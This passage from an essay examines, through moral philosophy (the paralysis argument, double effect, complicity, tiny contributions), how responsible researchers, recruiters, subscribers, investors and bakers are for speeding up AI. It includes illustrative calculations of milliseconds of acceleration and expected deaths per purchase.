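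307th thinks fear stops people from counting both the good and bad effects of their work. Frightened people doubt that they could make AI safer by becoming respected AI researchers who take the danger seriously, because the effect is so uncertain. Yet they readily believe that one paper on capabilities could make things worse, which is also uncertain. This seems plausible, but people who want a job at an AI company have the opposite temptation and may exaggerate how much caution they would bring to the company.

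### Warnings that speed up AI

Hendrycks had already made a similar objection, that anyone who opposes safety research merely because it makes companies more willing to deploy AI would also have to oppose warnings about AI, since warnings attract investment. Hendrycks concluded that such extreme sensitivity "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning leads to a conclusion its supporters can't accept.

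This is also a reductio, but advocates of withdrawal will find it harder to dismiss than the one about hermits. Soares could perhaps imagine living in the woods, but he could not have asked people to stop advancing capabilities without drawing attention to AI. For the same reason, nobody who held the possibility version of the rule could consistently tell others about it.

Warnings may have sped up AI a great deal. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. He thought that ideas about alignment, and the effective altruist and rationalist communities that spread them, had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He believed this had greatly affected AI timelines, and said he would feel better about a world without the three companies, though he was quite uncertain. In another discussion,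 one commenter guessed that people worried about existential risk had made the founding of OpenAI more than 50% likelier. Someone else asked what these communities had done to help found DeepMind.

People who recruit others to work on AI safety therefore have to ask whether they are answerable for the AI companies. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) wants many more people to do this recruiting. Bergal works at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), on a team that gave away over $150 million in 2025. The team's grants pay for courses, student groups and conferences, among other things. In 2023 the team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and 60% named something it funded among the four main influences on their careers. Bergal warns that the sample may be unrepresentative, partly because the team found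 some respondents through organisations that do such recruiting.

One commenter replied that the three companies were, loosely speaking, results of this kind of work. The commenter wasn't sure they should count, but thought that if they did, the work had probably done much more harm than good so far. Habryka answered that anyone who counts harms so broadly must count benefits just as broadly. The movement has a long public record of worrying about AI, and people now turn to it for advice on what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from acceleration, though he found it "pretty plausible" that the overall effect was negative. Another participant thought that without the movement, AI wouldn't have arrived much later and people would have been less prepared for it.

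Some evidence suggests that the work has had benefits. *Best practices already exist* (2026), by the founder of the training programme ML4Good, argues that competent government AI agencies exist largely because of a decade of this work. By mid-2026, 39 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. But AI became much more impressive over the same period, and some of those politicians would surely have noticed on their own. A defender of the movement could make the same argument about the companies, since others would have wanted to build AGI once it looked profitable.

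Habryka is right that costs and benefits should be held to the same standard, but this doesn't establish which are larger. It does show that the movement can't use the joke about hermits to excuse itself. A baker's influence on AI is only conceivable, while people who know the movement well believe it helped found the leading companies. Someone can reject the possibility version of the rule and still conclude that the warnings did more harm than good.

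The balance of benefits and harms from recruiting could be different today. The participant who defended the movement pointed out that AI now attracts huge sums from people with no interest in catastrophic risk, so further recruiting should speed up AI much less than it once did. Another commenter on Bergal's post worried that training programmes still supply workers for capabilities research.

One reply used invented numbers, supposing that the world has 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and that MATS sends 500 more people into each field. The ratio would improve from 10:1 to 7:1, but that doesn't guarantee a better outcome. On Christiano's guesses, 5% more capabilities researchers would speed up AI by about 1.5%. If a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, a year of that speedup would cancel 15% of a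 year's safety progress. The 500 new safety researchers would easily make up for this if they increased safety progress by 50%. But if extra people add as little to safety research as Christiano thinks they add to AI progress, the gain would also be about 15%, and the programme would have no net benefit.

The real figures are much more favourable. An analysis of MATS alumni found that 49% were working on alignment or control, another 29% were doing independent alignment research, and only 1.4% were working on capabilities. Someone from MATS later estimated that there were eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. That person now thinks a typical new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capabilities researchers, though ten is also plausible. On either estimate, the programme does far more good than harm.

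These figures rest on the assumption that safety jobs help. One critic objected that some alignment work makes current models reliable enough for companies to keep developing AI but won't work on much more intelligent models, so it may mainly speed up capabilities. Habryka expects recruiting to do good if it puts people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, and to do harm if it puts them where the incentives favour building more powerful AI. By that test, placing someone in a safety job at an AI company could count against a training programme.

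## Moral responsibility for remote and unintended effects

Some people hold the AI safety movement's recruiters partly responsible for the leading AI companies, but nobody blames the bakers who sold the founders their lunch. The obvious explanation is that the recruiters made more difference. Another is that responsibility also depends on whether someone caused a harm or only failed to prevent it, whether they intended it, and whether somebody else freely chose it. A principle of this kind might excuse the bakers without requiring an estimate of how much they sped up AI.

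Consequentialists, who think an act's outcomes settle whether it is right, see little need for such principles. Non-consequentialists think other things matter too, and most of them believe that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. This belief seems to avoid the hermitage objection, since people can't be blamed much for everything they fail to prevent. But *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019; journal publication 2021) argues that the belief makes matters much worse because, combined with some facts about cause and effect, it seems to forbid almost everything people do, including things unrelated to AI.

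### The paralysis argument

Southan, in *Summary*, a short guide to the paper, finds six assumptions in the argument. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. Doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm.
2. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit.
3. Providing a benefit is no better than allowing someone to receive an equal one.
4. The moral importance of what people do depends mainly on its indirect, long-run effects.
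5. People have no reason to expect more good than harm among those effects.
6. People who stay still allow the future to happen and don't make it happen.

If all six are true, people should do as little as possible.

The first two come from cases like one by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver hurrying to save five people from the tide can reach them in time only by running over someone on a narrow path. Most people think the driver must not do it. The principle that killing is worse than letting die doesn't fully explain why, because running over the one person also actively saves the five. Non-consequentialists therefore need to say that harming someone is worse than helping someone else is good. Benefits seem to work differently. If a doctor can use a vial of medicine to save one person or let a colleague use it to save five, the doctor should hand it over, because saving someone personally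 earns no extra credit.

MacAskill and Mogensen's main example of indirect effects is a drive to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays other people on the road, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Nothing that child or its descendants do would have happened without the drive. An average American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand accidents are fatal, so roughly one driver in a hundred is involved in a fatal accident. Over the centuries, one trip to the supermarket could therefore cause thousands of deaths and prevent about as many. MacAskill and Mogensen concede that a single trip may not change any conception, but they think the risk is large enough for their argument.

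They compare driving to rolling a pair of enchanted dice. A low roll saves a life, a high roll kills someone, and whoever rolls gets a dollar. Most non-consequentialists would refuse to roll, yet someone who drives to buy groceries seems to be rolling such dice repeatedly.

Some invented numbers show why staying at home comes out ahead. Suppose that a saved life counts as 1, a death someone allows as −1 and a death someone causes as −3. If the driver has the same small probability *p* of causing a death as of preventing one, the expected value of driving is

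*p* × 1 − *p* × 3 = −2*p*.

Someone who stays at home also leaves a future in which some people die and others live, but only allows it, so the value is *p* × 1 − *p* × 1 = 0. Each remote effect adds a little to the case for staying at home, and there are so many that together they outweigh the benefit of getting groceries. They would also outweigh the benefit of saving a child's life, because the child's descendants would go on affecting the world.

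MacAskill and Mogensen intend the argument as a reductio of the usual non-consequentialist principles, not as advice to live this way. Even moving to a bomb shelter in Utah would not satisfy those principles, since people would have to buy the shelter, travel there and stock it with food.

Nye (2014) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Chaos and Constraints* by considering the weather. If a butterfly's wings can set off a tornado, so can a person's small movements. Even a hermit who tends a garden as little as possible and otherwise stays still makes millions of these movements in a lifetime, and some of them will probably kill people. Nye infers that any plausible principle against causing harm would require people to waste away or kill themselves, which he takes as a reason to reject such principles. MacAskill and Mogensen think chaos theory is a distraction and that the effects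 on who gets born are enough to make the argument.

### Attempts to escape paralysis

MacAskill and Mogensen argue against the natural reply to the paralysis argument, that nobody is responsible for effects they can't foresee. Unforeseeable effects can't be all those that people aren't certain of, or reckless driving would be fine. Nor can they be effects whose probability is below some fixed level. Imagine someone about to press a button that has slightly less than that probability of killing one person, who then learns that it could kill a million with the same probability. That person obviously needs to think again. The level therefore has to depend on how bad the effect would be, and the paralysis argument already weighs probability against badness in this way.

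Another reply is that the links between a drive and a distant death are too complex for the driver to count as doing harm. On some theories, a person does harm only if every link in the chain is of the right kind, and in a chain this long, some link probably isn't. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an illusionist who has a machine with millions of hidden parts. Pressing its button will kill the person in the middle of the front row. Nobody knows how the machine works, but a volunteer who presses the button has clearly killed someone.

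A drive leaves nobody worse off in expectation, because for any particular person, now or in the future, it is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that this isn't enough to make the drive acceptable, using a case from Frances Kamm. A town could buy an ambulance whose computer prevents it from braking for a pedestrian when stopping would lead to more deaths among the patients on board. Everyone in town would be more likely to survive with this ambulance, yet buying it still seems wrong.

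Others might say that people can't complain about the drive if they would never have lived without it. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that many non-consequentialists reject this account of harm, and that the drive also affects many people who would have existed anyway. For example, someone born only because of the drive might later hit one of these people with a car. MacAskill and Mogensen expect hundreds or thousands of years to pass before an act has changed the identity of everyone it affects.

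MacAskill and Mogensen worry most about the objection that staying still can also be a way of doing harm. If an earthquake throws one person on top of another, who will suffocate unless the first person moves, lying there seems much more like killing than like letting die. They think such cases are unusual, but they aren't fully confident that their argument requires people to keep still. If it doesn't, they expect it to require something nearly as bad, such as never planning anything and giving in to every impulse.

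They also consider the reply that people aren't responsible for effects that depend on other people's free choices, which matters a great deal for AI and is discussed separately below.

MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to weigh long-term harms against long-term benefits instead of short-term ones. Someone trying to prevent human extinction might be justified in causing such harms, because the benefit they aim at is as large as the whole future. But this permits only work of that kind, so everything people do must be "at the service of posterity". An AI safety researcher's work might qualify, but a baker would have to change jobs. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that this is extremely demanding, and point out that consequentialism makes similar demands.

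In *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum doubts that even this works, because anything that makes a long human future more likely also makes enormous future suffering more likely. If harms count for much more than benefits, preventing extinction looks worse than doing nothing. One reader asked whether people could work on preventing that suffering instead. This would avoid the objection but leave even fewer jobs that people could take.

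### Causing harm without raising the risk of it

The same critic suggests that people are wrong to count every difference they make to the future as harm they have done. Suppose a driver cuts off a stranger who is on his way to rob a bank, so the robbery happens a few minutes later and somewhat differently. In one sense the driver caused the robbery that took place, but didn't harm the victims. A reader added that when scientists say carbon emissions caused floods in Lisbon, they mean that emissions made such floods more likely, not that the rain would have fallen differently without them, which is true of almost anything.

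*The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) builds a full reply on a similar idea. It argues that when an act doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. An earlier thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), gives the example of somebody who balances a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, which endangers the drivers below. If a rock is already there and somebody replaces it with an identical one, the new rock is just as likely to fall, though probably at a different moment. It may kill someone who would otherwise have lived, but the act is much easier to justify because it put no driver in more danger than before. Driving to the supermarket is similar, in that it may change who is killed without raising anyone's risk beforehand.

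The town's ambulance is a problem for this reply because it lowers everyone's overall risk of death. Unruh answers that people should look at each kind of harm separately. A company may not sell a product that causes one cancer just because it also prevents another. Similarly, the ambulance makes residents more likely to be run over and killed, and better care for patients doesn't offset that risk.

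*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* objects to judging acts by everyone's prospects beforehand. On that view, if killing one person to save several improves everyone's prospects, people should commit in advance to doing it, which would leave little of the principle that killing is worse than letting die. Unruh can reply that such a commitment makes everyone more likely to be a victim of that kind of killing. But this reply depends heavily on how finely people divide harms into kinds. A trip to the supermarket raises, from zero, the risk of dying in an accident with a driver who would not exist without that trip. Unruh needs a reason not to count this as a separate kind of harm.

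Even so, Unruh's reply works well for AI. The paralysis argument depends on ignorance, since the shopper doesn't know whether the trip will do more harm or good in the long run. But people who do capabilities research while believing that earlier AI is more dangerous expect their work to raise everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe, so it resembles putting a new rock on the bridge. The baker has no comparable reason to expect that baking bread will raise this risk.

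Perhaps baking does raise the risk very slightly, because a richer world spends more on AI. Under another of Unruh's principles, people may impose small risks on others if forbidding that kind of act would take over their lives. For example, they may use a gas oven, though it could explode, but they may not drop stones from a balcony for fun. Unruh thinks this principle can't solve the paralysis problem, where serious harm is almost certain. But one bakery is extremely unlikely to make the difference between safety and an AI catastrophe, so the principle permits baking.

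The implications of Unruh's view for safety research are less clear. A paper might make AI safer and also bring it a few minutes closer. If dying because AI came too early and dying because it was badly aligned are the same kind of harm, the paper can lower the overall risk, and the researcher may publish it. If they are different kinds, the researcher is in the same position as the company that prevents one cancer and causes another. The view also rules out defending capabilities research on the ground that superintelligence would cure diseases. Bostrom's simplest model, in which a dangerous launch raises everyone's life expectancy, looks rather like the case for buying the ambulance.

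### Intended and foreseen harm

Another way to avoid paralysis is to say that intentions matter. According to the doctrine of double effect, harm is harder to justify when someone intends it, either as a goal or as a means to one, than when they only foresee it as a side effect. Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, credits David O'Brien with suggesting that this would answer MacAskill and Mogensen. The shopper may know that the trip will lead to deaths somewhere, but doesn't intend them and doesn't need them to get milk. Under the doctrine, foreseen harm can still make an act wrong if it outweighs the expected benefit.

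The doctrine clearly protects the baker, but it also protects someone who trains OpenAI's next model. That researcher wants a more capable AI, and a catastrophe is neither the goal nor a means to it. The extra objection to intended harm therefore doesn't apply, even if the researcher thinks a catastrophe is likely. One could still object that the expected harm exceeds the benefit, but that is the expected-harm version of the rule, which doesn't need a doctrine about intentions.

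The purpose version concerns a different intention, that of making AI more capable. It applies to the researcher, but a more capable AI isn't itself a harm, so anyone who considers the aim wrong has to explain why. If the explanation is that people who try to advance AI usually advance it most, as Soares seems to think, then intention is only evidence of how much harm to expect.

Intending harm is also hard to define. Nye points out that a surgeon who takes a healthy person's organs to save five patients could claim to intend only the removal. The donor's death contributes nothing to saving the five, so on a strict reading the surgeon doesn't intend it. Most people would want the doctrine to forbid this operation, and they could extend it to anyone who intends an effect on a person's body that turns out to harm that person. That covers the surgeon but not the AI researcher, who doesn't intend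 to affect anybody's body.

Nye's main objection is that following the doctrine can lead people to do more harm. In one of his cases, someone can save five people from a cannon only by dropping bombs. The bombs will destroy the cannon's ammunition and also kill bystanders, whose deaths would make the gunners surrender. A mind-reading demigod will shield three of the four bystanders if the bomber intends to kill the other one, but all four will die if the bomber intends only to destroy the ammunition. The doctrine favours the bombing that kills four, and Nye calls the desire to avoid a bad intention when three more people will die as a result "preposterously narcissistic".

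The purpose version has a similar problem. Suppose a company can solve a safety problem in either of two ways. It can deliberately build a more capable model to study, which brings dangerous AI one day closer, or use a method meant only for safety that is certain to bring it four days closer. If the benefits are the same and large enough to justify either, the purpose version forbids the first plan and allows the second. Such cases do not seem to be rare, since safety research with large side effects is exactly what Conjecture complains about, and the purpose version gives nobody a reason to avoid it.

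Chappell doubts that the doctrine would satisfy most non-consequentialists anyway, because the driver who runs over one person to reach five doesn't intend that death either. He suspects that people's intuitions mostly depend on how noticeable a victim is, so harm to someone they can see or touch seems terrible, while harm to an unknown person in the distant future hardly bothers them. That would explain why blaming the shopper sounds absurd, but it wouldn't justify excusing the shopper. It may also explain why engineers who would never run anyone over are comfortable with work they think has some chance of killing everyone.

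### Harm through other people's choices

Many other people's decisions separate the baker's bread from an AI catastrophe. Perhaps a person whose action leads to harm through someone else's free choice doesn't do that harm, or does it only in a weaker sense. The philosopher Warren Quinn suggested, more narrowly, that the usual principle against doing harm might not cover harm that is remote from what a person does and more directly traceable to other people's wrongdoing.

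MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an arms trader whose customer, a brutal dictator, will use the weapons to murder civilians. The trader should refuse to sell, even though the dictator will do the killing and could buy the weapons elsewhere. If the trader sells, people may hesitate to say that he killed anyone. Foot similarly observed that having someone killed isn't strictly killing them, but she thought it seemed just the same morally.

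The argument between Dai and a commenter under *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* is a good test of this limit. The commenter said capabilities research differs from work on visible safety problems because capabilities research "directly involves building a dangerous thing". Dai replied that capabilities research also does harm only through other people's decisions, and asked about someone who makes a theoretical advance that is very useful for capabilities but builds nothing.

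Dai seems right that other people's choices can't separate the two kinds of work. A principle that excuses the baker because of other people's choices would also excuse almost everyone who builds dangerous AI. It would excuse the safety researcher, the theorist, and the engineers who train the model, as long as an executive decides whether to release it. Only the executive would still be responsible, and even the executive could blame the AI if an AI's decisions count as free choices.

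Someone could say that another person's choice excuses a contributor only if the contributor couldn't have expected it. This gives sensible answers for the arms trader, who knows what the dictator will do, for OpenAI's engineers, who know that the company intends to release its models, and for the baker, who can't predict what customers will do after breakfast. But a safety researcher can often expect a release too, especially after being told that a particular problem is the only thing delaying it. Dai's complaint about solving visible problems would then still apply, and the researcher would have to ask whether the release would do more harm than the solution prevents.

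The commenter still had a point about degree. A dangerous AI may need only one careless decision to cause a disaster, while harm from safety research usually requires leaders to notice the solution, release a model because of it and overlook some other serious problem. Each further step makes the harm less likely. But this argument depends on the probability of harm, not on whether the steps are human choices. The victim of the illusionist's machine was certain to die even though the machine had millions of steps.

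### Cooperation in wrongdoing

Catholic moral theologians have a more detailed account of how people share responsibility for what others do. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological ethics* (2011), their tradition has held that nobody may ever intentionally kill an innocent person. The tradition is more flexible about people who help a wrongdoer, because almost anyone who works or trades will sometimes do so.

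The eighteenth-century theologian Alphonsus Liguori gave the standard definitions. Formal cooperation means sharing the wrongdoer's bad intention, and it is always wrong. Material cooperation means helping with the act without sharing the intention, and a good enough reason can justify it. How good the reason must be depends partly on how close the help is to the wrong act. Someone who drives the getaway car because they want a burglary to succeed cooperates formally. A mechanic who repairs the car, knowing what it is for but wanting only to be paid, cooperates materially and fairly closely (proximately). The people who made the spare parts cooperate only remotely, if at all.

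The job-seeker who asked about programming web pages for OpenAI could use this doctrine if it is wrong for OpenAI to train its next model. The doctrine can't establish that, since it only covers how far guilt for a wrong act extends to people who help. If the training is wrong, a programmer who takes the job in order to help OpenAI build the model cooperates formally and should leave. One who takes it because they need the salary cooperates materially. Web pages are some distance from the training, so supporting a family might be reason enough to stay, at least until another job turns up. Somebody who maintains the training software would need a much better reason, while the baker across the street is so remote that earning an ordinary living is reason enough.

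This doesn't condemn ordinary economic activity, and it fits the common feeling that making web pages is worse than making bread but not as bad as training models. It also explains why the job-seeker found the question hard, since the answer depends partly on their motives and alternatives.

But the doctrine gives odd results when people have different attitudes to the same project. A receptionist who loves OpenAI's mission shares its aim, and so may do wrong by answering the phone, while a bored engineer who works only for the money might have an excuse. Theologians deny that excuse to people who carry out part of the wrong act themselves, which would include anyone who trains the model. But a lender who cares only about the interest might still be excused for lending the company a billion dollars for chips.

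The idea of formal cooperation is also hard to apply to safety researchers at OpenAI, because the verdict depends on how someone describes what the company is doing wrong. These researchers want the company to build AGI, but safely. If the wrong is building AGI at all before anyone understands it, they share the company's aim and cooperate formally, which is always wrong, however much good they do. If the wrong is building it recklessly, they don't share the aim, and their work needs only a good enough reason, which they may well have.

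Remoteness by itself is a doubtful excuse. Nye imagines a driver who can reach five drowning people by either of two roads. Taking one road crushes one person directly under a platform, and taking the other crushes four through a contraption with hundreds of moving parts. It would be ridiculous to choose the road that kills four because the deaths are more remote. Unruh similarly thinks that someone who tips a chemical into a well, knowing it will eventually turn poisonous, does harm even if the victims won't drink the water for many years.

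Remoteness therefore seems to matter mainly because people usually know less about distant effects and have less influence over them. That is normally true of a baker, but not of a lender who knows that the loan will pay for the chips that train the next model, however many transactions come in between.

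## Tiny contributions through buying, investing and ordinary work

Someone who lends a billion dollars for chips can expect to speed up AI noticeably. Most people contribute far less, by paying for a subscription, holding a pension or buying a loaf of bread, and they may reasonably wonder whether such small amounts matter.

### How closely the economy is tied to AI

*The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) reports that US businesses spent the equivalent of 2.5% of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and the shells of data centres in the third quarter of 2026. The average from 2009 to 2024 was 1.3%, so AI probably explains most of the increase. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX were together investing at an annual rate of $1 trillion, about three times as much as at the start of 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that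 building US data centres will take about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railways or electrification took during their booms.

Mowshowitz allows investment in the largest technology companies because they have practically unlimited cash, but this reason is weaker than it was in 2023. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that in 2026, for the first time, the combined investment of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent company will exceed the cash from their operations. They therefore depend more on lenders and outside investors than before.

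Many people are invested in AI without having chosen to be. Bianco (2026), in *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, counts 41 AI-related companies that make up almost 49% of the main US share index, though eight of them are utilities. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) reports that Anthropic will join another large index, the Nasdaq-100, on 21 December. Funds that copy this index will have to buy Anthropic's shares whatever their customers think of the company. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) puts the money in these funds at over $800 billion, so a $6 billion purchase would put about $75 of every $10,000 in them into Anthropic.

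Even more people use AI directly. OpenAI had over a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By December, ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, and more than 100 million of them paid for it, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

It is therefore getting harder to live an ordinary life with no connection to AI. But as spending on AI grows, any one person's money becomes a smaller share of it.

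### Harm that nobody makes noticeably worse

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented the best-known case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers used to have one victim each. Each torturer turned a switch a thousand times. No single turn made a difference the victim could feel, but by the end the pain was severe. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anybody's pain noticeably worse.

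Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly, because an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. If he is right, the fact that OpenAI wouldn't notice one cancellation doesn't by itself excuse a ChatGPT subscriber. But the comparison doesn't show that subscribing is wrong, because people subscribe to ChatGPT for its usefulness, while the torturers' acts do nobody any good.

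Shelly Kagan gave a different answer in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). He imagined a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 customers have bought one. Most purchases change nothing, but one in 25 causes the butcher to order 25 more chickens. Customers don't know which purchase this will be, so each should expect to add

1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

Kagan thought the torturers' case must work in a similar way. If a victim starts the day comfortable, ends it in agony, and is asked after every turn whether it hurts more than at the start, the answer has to change at some point. Some turns must therefore make a difference, and each torturer risks making one of them.

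Julia Nefsky denied this in her reply to Kagan the same year. The victim's answer could change without any change in the pain, because "hurts more" is vague, just as "heap" is. There may be no particular turn that makes the pain worse, in which case a torturer who counts only expected effects has no reason to stop. This objection is less of a problem for AI than for pain, because whether a catastrophe kills someone is hardly ever vague, and the number of chips a company orders isn't vague either.

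Nefsky later argued, in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), that an act can help to prevent a harm even if it makes no difference to whether the harm happens. It helps if the harm might happen partly because too few people act in that way. Cancelling a subscription could help in this sense if AI companies might run short of money partly because many people cancelled. That seemed unlikely for OpenAI in 2026, when its number of customers was growing quickly.

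In a 2019 paper on this reply to consequentialism's critics, Mark Budolfson raised a more practical doubt about Kagan's arithmetic. Real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and farms and wholesalers adjust their plans for many reasons besides last week's sales. So one customer's chance of changing how many chickens a farm raises may be far below one in 25, and the expected effect far below one chicken.

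Slack can't make everybody's effect disappear, though. If 10,000 fewer sales would lead farms to raise 8,000 fewer chickens, each lost sale must prevent 0.8 of a chicken on average. The effects could still be very uneven, since the first thousand lost sales might only lead to more waste and the rest might close a farm. Someone who knows that hardly anyone else is giving up chicken could therefore reasonably expect to achieve less than the average, as could someone who cancels a subscription alone.

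Philosophers have had much the same argument about climate change. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked whether it is wrong to drive a wasteful car on a sunny Sunday just for fun. Climate change will happen whether or not he goes, and he could find no defensible moral principle that forbids the drive. He thought people should instead press their governments to act. This is close to 307th's position on AI.

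John Nolt roughly estimated in 2011 that an average American's lifetime emissions cause serious suffering or death for one or two people. This is consistent with the claim that one drive makes very little difference, because a lifetime contains many thousands of drives, and a tiny harm repeated that often can become a serious one.

### A subscription, an index fund and a loaf of bread

A rough calculation shows what small amounts might mean for AI. Its assumptions are only illustrative. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*, or $240 a year. Suppose that OpenAI spends all of this on developing AI, and that the world spends $1 trillion a year on AI, roughly what Klein's six companies invest. Suppose also that 1% more money makes AI progress 0.3% faster, the proportion that Christiano guessed for researchers. A year has about 31.6 million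 seconds, so the subscription brings AI closer by

240 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 × 0.3 × 31,600,000 ≈ 0.0023 seconds,

or 2.3 milliseconds. If the world spent only $500 billion, it would be about 4.5 milliseconds.

Even a speedup this small could matter, because faster AI could affect everyone. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, each year lost would then mean 80 million expected deaths. The subscription's share would be about 0.006 of a death, or one death for every 174 people who subscribe for a year. If all 100 million paying users spent $240, they would together bring AI about two and a half days closer, causing 576,000 expected deaths.

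People who doubt that delay helps will estimate a much lower harm. Even those who think it helps have to subtract the deaths that AI might prevent. Bostrom puts deaths at 170,000 a day. If a successful superintelligence would end nearly all of them, a year's delay could allow up to 62 million deaths. Subtracting those would remove more than three-quarters of the harm.

An index fund's effect is less direct. About $4,900 of every $10,000 put into a fund that copies the main US index buys shares in Bianco's AI-related companies, but that money goes to whoever sold the shares, not to the companies. The companies benefit only if the purchase raises their share price slightly, which makes it cheaper for them to sell new shares or pay staff in shares. If every $100 of shares bought led to $1 of extra AI spending, the $4,900 would lead to $49.

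Buying newly issued shares is different because the company gets the money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). An investor who bought $10,000 of new shares that Anthropic could not otherwise have sold would have had about 200 times the effect of someone who put $10,000 in the index fund.

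AI makes up an estimated 1.2% of the whole economy. If the same share of the price of a $4 loaf of bread eventually reaches AI, that is about 5 cents.

| Purchase | Extra AI spending | AI arrives earlier by | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus for a year | $240 | 2.3 milliseconds | 0.006 |
| $10,000 in an index fund | $49 | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.001 |
| $10,000 of new Anthropic shares | $10,000 | 95 milliseconds | 0.24 |
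| A loaf of bread | 5 cents | 0.0005 milliseconds | 0.000001 |

US regulators often value preventing a death at $10 million or more. At $10 million, the risk from buying the loaf amounts to about $12 of harm, three times the loaf's price. Someone who accepts these assumptions therefore can't defend buying bread by pointing out how small the effect is.

A better defence is that people who don't buy bread will buy rice instead, and some of that money will reach AI too, so the difference is probably close to zero. The 1.2% is also an average, so Budolfson's point about averages applies. Investors pay for data centres because they expect AI to make money, not because bakeries are doing well, so one more loaf probably adds much less than 5 cents.

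People can also offset the harm. Suppose the world spends $1 billion a year on safety research, again an invented figure, and that extra money speeds up this research in the same proportion as it speeds up AI. Christiano guessed that a month of faster AI does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. The donation that would offset a ChatGPT subscription is then

$240 × 10 × ($1 billion ÷ $1 trillion) = $2.40.

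If the factor *C* is 30 rather than Christiano's 10, the donation needed would be $7.20. If the research does nothing for safety, no donation to it would be large enough.

A good safety donation reduces the same risk that the subscription adds to, for the same people, before anybody has suffered. That makes it different from paying for permission to hit someone, although offsetting a harm can seem similar. Someone who subscribes and donates enough leaves nobody in more danger overall, which should satisfy Unruh's principle. A donation to a malaria charity is harder to defend this way because it protects different people from a different danger. It would also cost more, about $29 to offset the subscription if the charity saves a life for every $5,000.

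The option of offsetting also makes becoming a hermit look like a poor way to reduce the risk. If a baker adds $60,000 a year to the economy and 1.2% of it, or $720, goes to AI, the baker could cancel the harm by closing the shop and moving to the woods. Giving $7.20 a year to useful safety research would also cancel it, and the baker could stay in business.

### Taking part without making a difference

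All these calculations assume that people are responsible only for the difference they make. Christopher Kutz rejected this assumption in *Complicity* (2000). One of his main examples is the bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part. The firestorm would have been about as bad without any one crew, so each airman could say he had made no difference. Kutz thought they were accountable anyway, because each had deliberately contributed to what they did together.

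On this view, responsibility depends on whether somebody means to take part in a joint activity. This avoids one odd result of the Catholic doctrine of cooperation, that caring only about the money can be an excuse. An engineer who works on OpenAI's next model only for the salary still knowingly does part of the job. If training the model is wrong, the engineer shares responsibility for it, even if a colleague would have finished the same work a day later.

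The customers are harder to judge. Someone who pays for ChatGPT to get help with a spreadsheet isn't trying to help build the next model. Kutz also found similar cases more difficult, such as those of people who supply a wrongdoer without joining in, and drivers who together damage the atmosphere without a common plan. He thought they could still bear some responsibility, but his main principle applies to them less easily than to the airmen. It applies even less easily to somebody whose pension fund has to buy Anthropic shares because it tracks an index, and not at all to the baker.

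Kutz's view also implies that safety researchers at OpenAI are accountable for the company's work, since they take part in it, perhaps more knowingly than anyone else there. But they may have joined to make that work less dangerous, so being accountable for it doesn't settle whether joining was wrong. Someone who accepts Kutz's principle still has to ask how much good the researchers do.

### Wei Dai and the Anthropic investment

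Wei Dai, who warned about solving visible safety problems, once declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. Ngo estimated that Dai had missed a return of over 400 times his investment. A reader pointed out that Anthropic had since issued many new shares, which shrank early investors' stakes, and Dai relayed a corrected estimate of about 100 times. That estimate is probably too low now, because Anthropic later went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

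Dai's main reasons were that he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and its views on safety, didn't want to get personally involved in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe, and worried that owning shares would bias him in Anthropic's favour. These reasons had little to do with how much his money would speed up AI. His wish not to be involved sounds a lot like Kutz's view, while the other two reasons concern effects that a calculation of milliseconds leaves out.

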